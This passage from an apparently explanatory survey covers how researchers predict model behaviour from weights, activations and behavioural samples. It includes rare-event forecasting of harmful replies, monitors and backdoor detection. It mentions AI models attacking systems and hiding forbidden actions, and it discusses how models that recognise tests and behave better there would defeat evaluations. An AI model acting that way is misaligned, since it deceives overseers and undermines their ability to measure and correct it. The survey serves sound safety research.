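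The algorithm of Wu and colleagues instead carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, made up of cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances of single neurons and the covariances of pairs, which measure how two neurons vary together. Cumulants of order three and higher are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution is from one.

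A tiny network shows how this works:

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

z₂ = x₁

output = 2 × ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The inputs x₁ and x₂ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0. By the ordinary rules for adding random numbers, z₁ and z₂ also each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (for z₁, 0.36 + 0.64), but their covariance is 0.6. Cumulants of every order can be calculated exactly for this step, the multiplication by the weights.

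The network then applies the ReLU. If z follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average output is therefore 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399, calculated without running the network on any input.

A deeper network also needs the covariances after the ReLU, because the next layer mixes the neurons again. To find them, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the ReLU as a sum of polynomials suited to the bell curve. For two neurons like z₁ and z₂, with covariance c, this gives

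covariance after the ReLU = c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

With c = 0.6, these three terms are 0.1500, 0.0286 and 0.0009. They add up to 0.1795, and the exact value is 0.1796.

In a wide random network, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 for 256 neurons, so the later terms of the series are negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting the series short would cause an error that remains even in very wide networks. The algorithm avoids this by treating repeated neurons separately, using expansions of the powers of the ReLU. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, wider networks no longer gave more accurate estimates.

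The ReLU also turns a bell curve into a lopsided distribution that averages and covariances don't fully describe. The algorithm therefore tracks higher cumulants up to some order K and ignores the rest. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. But the table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons already has nearly 17 million entries. A factorized version stores such tables in compressed form, which cuts the work by roughly another factor of n.

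Wu and colleagues proved that this version needs computation proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of ε, so its advantage over sampling grows with the width of the network. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions (ReLU is not one), and a target error of at most about 1/n.

In tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was mostly 10 to 100, and sometimes over 100. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count operations, but some steps in the current code take a lot of time despite using few operations.

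The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 percent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always find no such event.

None of this applies directly to a chatbot. The guarantees don't cover trained weights, which have a structure that random numbers lack. Perhaps because of this structure, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest treating trained weights as part structure and part noise, and think finding the structure will probably require a record of the training. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for the messages people type. Even if it worked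 for a chatbot, it would estimate an average over many inputs, not the reply to any one of them.

Reasoning from a network's weights is a shortcut for one kind of prediction. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it can match or beat any other way of estimating the network's behaviour, if the training history is available. They point out that this would let someone estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

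### Language models as readers of weights

In early November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks were for by reading their weights as text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using several attempts per network and grading rules written in advance. Most of the networks were different from the original study's, so the scores in the table can't be used to rank the two models.

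| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the video game that a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Name the language that a small language model learned from | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find the attention head that continues repeated text | exact list in 3 of 3 models | 15 of 15 attempts, often with extra heads |
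| Pick the model that repeats the user's opinion | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

For the games and shapes, the models were given only printed numbers. In Kundu's last three tasks, Claude could also do calculations on the weights in Python, but it couldn't run the network. Claude recognized all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as a check. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), another replication, found that both Astra and Claude named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were getting information from the numbers.

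That information was often fairly superficial. In the original games, each input represents one type of object on one square of a 10-by-10 board. If an object never appears on a square, training leaves that input's small initial weights unchanged. A person can therefore also look at a simple heatmap of the first layer and see where things happen in the game, such as the paddle's row at the bottom of Breakout.

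Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the original study hadn't used. Astra worked out the layout every time and identified Whac-A-Mole from its nine holes in all three attempts. But it wrongly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it; the player has to stand still to whack it. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the movement almost perfectly, but it called the game Frogger and did not detect that the ship was firing.

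In other cases, the models relied on what they remembered. The Atari networks in Kundu's study read the console's 128 bytes of memory, so their first layers contain no picture of the board. Claude found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to published lists of what each byte means. It remembered no matching list for Ms. Pac-Man and failed in every attempt. When asked which language a model was trained on, it always answered "English", which was right for one model in three. For a test with simple control tasks, Kundu padded all the networks to the same shape, which happened to be the one used for the LunarLander benchmark. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

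Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tried to test whether Claude was reading a network's weights or relying on memory. One network sorted photos into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, four of vehicles and six of animals. Ahmed changed the order of the outputs without changing what the network could do. Claude correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs but named them by the order it remembered, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy. Claude said this network sorted photos of animals, and it identified the output for trees as "frog".

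Kundu's test with the opinionated models comes closer to predicting behaviour. Kundu trained three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google. One model in each pair was trained to answer questions correctly, and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude calculated how strongly each model's attention heads copied answer labels such as A or B, and correctly identified which model was which in all three pairs. However, this is a small sample, and the models that repeated the user's answer had learned a very simple habit that involved copying those labels.

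Goworek and colleagues tested how well Astra could find hidden behaviour by asking it which of two language models was harmful. It did worse when they gave it only the weights as text, with no way to run code.

| Harmful model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Learned during its whole training to write gibberish after a keyword | 10 of 10 |
| Learned the same thing in a short extra phase at the end | 7 of 10 |
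| Always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Inserts malicious links or refuses to help after a keyword | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning |

Guessing would give at least 7 correct out of 10 about 17 percent of the time, and at least 23 out of 32 about 1 percent of the time. Astra did not find the keyword or describe the harmful behaviour in any of the tests. Knowing that one of two models is suspicious is useful to an inspector, but it isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

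### When reading becomes exact prediction

In one experiment, two language models predicted a network's moves from its weights alone. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for Breakout number by number, without any training. They then gave its weights to Claude and to a separate copy of Astra, which could analyse them with Python but not run the network. Each wrote a program meant to choose the same moves as the network. Both programs did so in all 49,189 game positions tested.

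This worked because the network was a simple program to begin with. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and many of those were so large that the neurons acted as on-off switches. Two neurons tracked the ball's direction, four predicted where it would land, and the next layer moved the paddle there. A network trained to play Breakout uses nearly all its weights, most of them small, and doesn't divide these steps among separate neurons.

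Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, measured how well an explanation of a trained network predicts new outputs. They trained networks to estimate the risk of death for simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, and planted an unusual relationship in some of the data, such as a sharp rise in risk once a certain laboratory value passed 6. Astra had to find the relationship and write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Liu and Yang scored the formula on 5,000 test inputs by R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the formula does only as well as always predicting the average, and negative if it does worse.

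With only the weights and no tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, and the R² of its formulas ranged from 0.41 to 0.89. With 3,457 weights, it succeeded in four of six runs, and R² ranged from 0.33 to 0.88. In the two failed runs, Astra wrote that it couldn't do the calculations it had planned, and it described the network near one typical patient instead.

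The results changed when Astra had a calculator that let it run code on the network. It then found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, with an R² of at least 0.88. It did just as well when the weights were hidden and the calculator returned only the network's predictions, so seeing the weights did not measurably improve the results once Astra could experiment on the network.

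*Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in a 3-billion-parameter language model trained to read the weights of a small transformer and predict the transformer's output on a given text. The model learned to multiply weights by activations, but its accuracy stuck at 45 percent when it had to combine several such steps in one forward pass. According to Ahmed, the finished system does the calculation in stages, using ordinary code for some of them, and reaches up to 99 percent accuracy on small transformers.

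A reader who follows the weights and internal activity closely enough to predict an output is doing much the same work as the network itself. To predict the outputs for many inputs at once, the reader needs a compact rule, like the one in the hand-written Breakout network, and nobody has found a general way to extract such a rule from a large trained model.

### Reading activations during a run

Activations exist only once the model has started to process an input, so they can't help anyone predict its response to a message it hasn't received. But a long reply takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, and the activations in the first few may indicate how the reply will end.

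An attribution graph traces how a model produced one output. Researchers first break the activations into features that are easier to interpret than neurons, which undoes some of the superposition. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones and to the chosen token. Anthropic published such graphs for its Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

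The graph correctly predicted the effect of a change inside the network, which is good evidence that it described a real mechanism. But the researchers made it after the run, and it covers a single prompt. They also wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In a second round of Kundu's experiment with the opinionated models, Claude could write its own prompts and see which words each attention head attended to. It again picked the right model in all six runs, and also named a head that attended to the user's suggestion. Kundu checked these heads on 200 prompts that Claude had never seen. In every case, the head attended to the suggestion at least twice as much in the model that repeated opinions as in the honest one. The heads that Claude had named from the weights alone all failed this check, though it had chosen them for what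 they copy, not where they attend.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers train it on runs whose outcomes they know and then test it on other runs, so its score directly measures how well it predicts. In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues showed that the activations at a single token in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, contain information about several later tokens. Their best method matched the model's later predictions more than 48 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues used a probe for a simpler task, detecting whether a question is about the world or about somebody's beliefs. Their system then strengthens the attention heads for that type of question.

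A probe detects only what its training examples covered, so one trained to detect refusals won't reveal that a model is about to invent a source.

Other tools translate activations into words without requiring researchers to choose a question in advance. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two of them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages the Jacobians at many token positions to produce one table of numbers per layer. Each table converts its layer's activations into a list of words for the concepts the model represents there. Some positions add a lot of noise, so the newer J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, the J++ lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

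That checks whether the translation is faithful, but even a faithful translation may not be enough to predict the reply. Ahmed also mentions Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and natural-language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations without labelled examples.

The best-known test of how well written explanations predict a model's internal activity is a 2023 study from OpenAI. GPT-4 described what each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, responds to, and then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Even a description with a perfect score would predict only the neuron's activity, not the model's answer.

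### Complete explanations or useful monitors

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully explaining neural networks is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had hoped to do this by breaking networks into interpretable parts and describing how those parts work together. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

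Developers are trying to predict behaviour from weights and internal activity partly because they need results now. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

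Lindsey is more hopeful about translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools for its deployed models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

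Other researchers still pursue fuller accounts. Some work on parameter decomposition, which splits the weights of a dense model into components that may each have a recognizable function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their tests to the largest models if researchers find such components. Wang and colleagues want to use AI agents to automate the search for mechanisms. Wu and colleagues want estimates based on the whole network rather than a few examples, but they don't need an account that humans can follow.

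The amount of material to inspect is a problem for all of these methods. Goworek and colleagues note that current methods find millions of features in a model, and that the J-lens produces more text about a model's workings than the model writes. They suggest having language models do the repetitive inspection, which would be useful even if the models were no better at it than people.

A monitor can catch a harmful reply before it reaches the user, and it only has to recognize trouble in conversations that take place. A developer can't use it before release to predict what the model would do in new situations. A complete explanation of the model might make that possible, but so far researchers have one only for very small networks or networks designed to be readable. Monitors for large models already exist, so it makes sense to improve them first. Developers still have to estimate a monitor's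 error rate by testing it on sample conversations, so they need to know how well those samples represent future ones.

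## Forecasts made from samples of behaviour

A developer can also predict a model's behaviour without explaining it, by running the model on sample inputs and using the results to forecast what it will do on later ones. This doesn't require examining the model's internals. Some sampling methods do use the weights or activations, but only to estimate the chance of rare outputs with less work.

### What a clean test shows

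Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and sees no failures. If the model failed 1 percent of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent. The true rate could be higher, but this result would then be even less likely. For n runs without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

Smaller tests can easily miss a failure rate of this size. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure.

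| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and their prompts come from the same source as the later inputs. If a tester runs one prompt 300 times, the bound applies to that prompt alone. Running 30 prompts ten times each is worse than running 300 different prompts once each. If one prompt in 50 always causes a failure, a set of 30 prompts has a 55 percent chance of containing none of the failing ones, however often each is repeated.

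### A failure probability for each prompt

A single reply shows whether the model failed, but not how likely it was to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to that prompt shows a given behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.001 nearly always looks safe in a single run.

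Many prompts have a small but nonzero probability of eliciting a given behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful questions without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each question they collected one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1. Another language model judged which replies were harmful.

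| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This strongly supports Joshi and colleagues' objection to testing with greedy replies. The figures in the last column may be too high, though, because the judge can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of questions with no harmful replies would appear to have one.

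Drawing 10,000 replies per question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They first made an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which made harmful replies much more common. They then sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for the difference:

estimate = average of h × (reply's probability in the original model / its probability in the unsafe version)

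Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose there is only one possible harmful reply, with a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the unsafe version. In 500 runs of the unsafe version, it will come up about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005, so the total is about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the reply's probability in the original model. In 500 runs of the original model, the reply would most likely never appear.

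In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the weights, and they tried it only on single questions put to models that don't reason before answering.

Other researchers have developed methods that don't need an unsafe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but use its internal activity to regularly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the rare event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, search the space of whole replies with a random walk that favours unusual ones. Their experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories rather than their safety.

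Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much rewording changes the risk. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each question. For Llama-3.1-8B, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in eight million, but the riskiest paraphrase raised it to 28 percent. Even 10,000 runs of the original wording without a harmful response would not have revealed this risk.

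### Extrapolating to the riskiest prompt

Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a test of about 1,000 prompts. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1. Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

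ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

They then extend the line to the share of prompts relevant to the deployment's size. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, for example, the riskiest one should have roughly the score that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts can measure the first two rows of this table, and the other rows are forecasts.

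| One prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 100,000 | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 |

The test would almost certainly contain no harmful replies, but the forecast is that someone who sends a million prompts will find one that draws a harmful reply about 7 percent of the time. The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the score rose by 0.4 per step beyond the second row, the probability for one prompt in 100,000 would be 0.004 instead of 0.011.

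The reason for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line at the top end. The theory doesn't show that a language model's scores are of this type. Jones and colleagues assumed it, partly by analogy with how regularly a model's prediction error falls during training, and then tested the forecasts.

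For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to get instructions from four Claude models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

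The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last column is for a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bottom row is for forecasts from 1,000 prompts.

| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
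| Chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. However, 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. The straight line's forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

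The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance that at least one will is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they counted any reply containing a key piece of information as harmful, not just one fixed sentence. They estimated elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Haiku by repeated sampling. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17, whether measured as a plain difference or in powers of ten. They correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half in 75 percent of cases. This test is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it shows that the forecasts can be wrong about whether a reliable jailbreak exists.

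### Where the extrapolation fails

The forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of prompt that turn out to be riskiest. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked this with real user messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They chose messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest probability was too low.

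In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, a line fitted to 250 messages gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten) when compared with 2,050 other messages. This example was chosen to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of messages produced larger underestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into several parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. If the true curve bends away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test contains no prompts of a rare, risky kind, the forecast will be too low. More careful fitting can't correct this when the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

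Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. This training reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to leak less reduced that error by a factor of less than 6.

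In an early version of this training, the model became easier to forecast partly because it became less safe. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a new password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The final method blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. A version that changed the model very little reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters.

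### Events too rare to sample

Even when a model always takes the top token, a developer may want to know how often random inputs would produce a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation and studied it in trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and colleagues had some success with it in random networks, using cumulants.

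They generated inputs of eight types, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, and drew each token independently. The task was to estimate how often a model would give a chosen token the highest probability of coming next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and picked tokens that ranked first between once in a billion inputs and once in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs. With that many ordinary samples, an event with a probability of one in a billion has a 0.007 percent chance of appearing at least once.

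Two of their methods use importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues do, but change the inputs instead of the model. Both search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely and correct for how unlikely those inputs are. The first adjusts each position in the text separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

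The other approach estimates the event's probability without searching for an input that produces it. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into over four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. QLD treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

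Wu and Hilton give a reason to pursue methods like QLD even where searching works better. If a model computed SHA-256, the fingerprint function, nobody could find an input with a given fingerprint, but one could easily estimate how often that fingerprint occurs by treating the function's outputs as random.

To compare estimates, they used a measure called the Itakura-Saito loss:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

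Here p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the search methods often gave zero because they found no suitable input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula they fitted to known true probabilities.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have these true probabilities in practice. They replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero and can be set to penalise underestimates more than overestimates. They also introduce gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), a method that searches among activations instead of texts.

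GA-AMLS breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how far the chosen token's logit is above or below the highest other logit. It keeps the top 40 percent, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies randomly without letting any score fall below the cut-off. It then repeats this with a higher cut-off until the chosen token has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that met each round's cut-off. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4^23 is roughly one in a billion.

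The table gives average losses for the four-layer model. Lower is better, and the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, after adjustment | Parulekar and Liu, equal penalties | Parulekar and Liu, underestimates penalized more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input search, each position separately | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
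| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The input searches did best after the adjustment and worst without it, mainly because of their zero estimates. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for QLD, which improved its results.) With equal penalties, GA-AMLS was clearly best for the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with QLD for the two-layer one. QLD usually overestimates, so it scores better when underestimates are penalised more. A developer looking for possible catastrophes might prefer it for that reason. QLD is also much faster, taking 1.33 seconds for one estimate on the two-layer model, compared with 408 seconds for GA-AMLS.

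Five runs of GA-AMLS for the same token gave nearly the same estimate, but the errors varied widely between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten. Its error on a given token is therefore consistent (low error-incoherence), so repeating the method doesn't show how wrong an estimate is. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of the worst underestimates to the formula they use for the distribution of activations. The search can also reach activations that no real text would produce.

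These experiments are still far from the failures that worry developers. A chatbot's users don't pick each word independently, and harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens. Nobody has shown that either QLD or GA-AMLS works on a model of the size people use.

### Predicting success on a single task

A model's average score is a poor guide to how it will do on any one task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on the maths competition AIME, but that nobody can tell from this figure which problems it will solve. A separate predictor, called an assessor, can learn from a model's past results to estimate its chance of success on each new task.

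Earlier assessors often did badly on unfamiliar kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues' system, ADeLe, instead rates what each task demands on 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more and include logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model assigns the ratings by following written instructions that people can also apply. The system then works out the tested model's ability on each scale from how the model's success rate changes as the demand rises.

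Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though the other three are more than sufficient. An assessor trained on the demand ratings can make a more precise prediction than this comparison allows.

Two of the scales measure things that make a task harder or easier without changing the skill it requires. One is the volume of work, since a model that gets 98 percent of simple additions right will get all of a set of ten right only 82 percent of the time. The other is how unusual the task is, because a model may have memorized the answer to a common problem during training. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

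Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Assessors that used the demand ratings predicted success on single questions better than those based on text embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Sampling limits how accurate such predictions can be. If a model solves a problem in 60 percent of runs, a predictor that doesn't know the random numbers used in sampling can be right about a single run at most 60 percent of the time.

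ADeLe predicts whether a model can do a task, not whether it will. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for tendencies that affect safety or fairness. These may be harder to build than scales for ability, because a tendency to refuse or deceive doesn't obviously increase with task difficulty.

### Asking the model about itself

A model might be able to predict its own behaviour if it has information about itself that outsiders lack. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the first one's actual behaviour. This worked on simple tasks, but not on more complex or unfamiliar ones.

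Two studies from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether models can describe themselves accurately. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, using data that never described this habit, and the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, and found that a model's statements about its own predictions matched its actual probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

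A model can usefully describe its general habits even when it cannot forecast a particular reply. The description is also an output that depends on the prompt, so a developer has to check it against samples of the model's behaviour.

### When future inputs differ from the tests

These forecasts all assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing the test and deployment prompts from the same set. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the highest risk among new prompts, with good results, but they got the new prompts by randomly splitting a set of paraphrases. Nearly every question would have had versions on both sides of the split, so this mostly tested new wordings of the same questions.

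Schwarzer and Niekum tested a case where the assumption fails. In the password experiment, they fitted the line to only the mildest type of attack and used it to forecast the results of the other types. The squared error was 4.5 times as large as when both sets had the same mixture of attack types. Including the same difference in training restored most of the accuracy, but that requires samples of the later attacks.

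They also proved that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large deployment. Suppose one user prompt in a million belongs to a dangerous kind that the test source never produces. The two sources agree on 99.9999 percent of prompts, but a billion user prompts would include about a thousand of the dangerous kind.

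In practice, the inputs often change. Attackers look for prompts that work and share them, and people give a model new kinds of work when they find out what it can do. Past messages and small trial releases are useful sources of realistic test prompts, but they can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

The problem is worse if the model can tell tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from a test. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This shows that models can often recognize a test, but it doesn't show that they behave differently when they do.

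If models behaved better when they recognized a test, a clean result could be very misleading. Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90 percent of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1 percent, and it has a 74 percent chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure, compared with 4.9 percent if it recognized none of them. If it recognized every test, no number of clean runs would show how often it fails in real use.

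Wu and Hilton suggest a way around this. A tester could define a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real input some small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output over the whole range. The tester would have to define a catastrophe strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. This way, the tester wouldn't need to imitate real use convincingly, but would need to estimate extremely small probabilities in large models, which existing methods can't do.

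Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep forecasting after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk gets too high. Such a forecast would adjust to gradual changes in what people ask, but a new kind of attack could still succeed before the developer had any data on it.

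## What deployed systems show

Users of a commercial chatbot see only the text they send and the text they get back. The company running it can change the weights, the hidden instructions, the sampling software or the hardware at any time, and often doesn't announce it. When the chatbot starts to behave differently, users often can't tell which of these has changed.

*Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons why identical requests to a model can get different outputs: deliberate sampling, silent model updates, numerical rounding and expert routing. Deliberate sampling is the noise term, an update usually changes the weights, and rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic.

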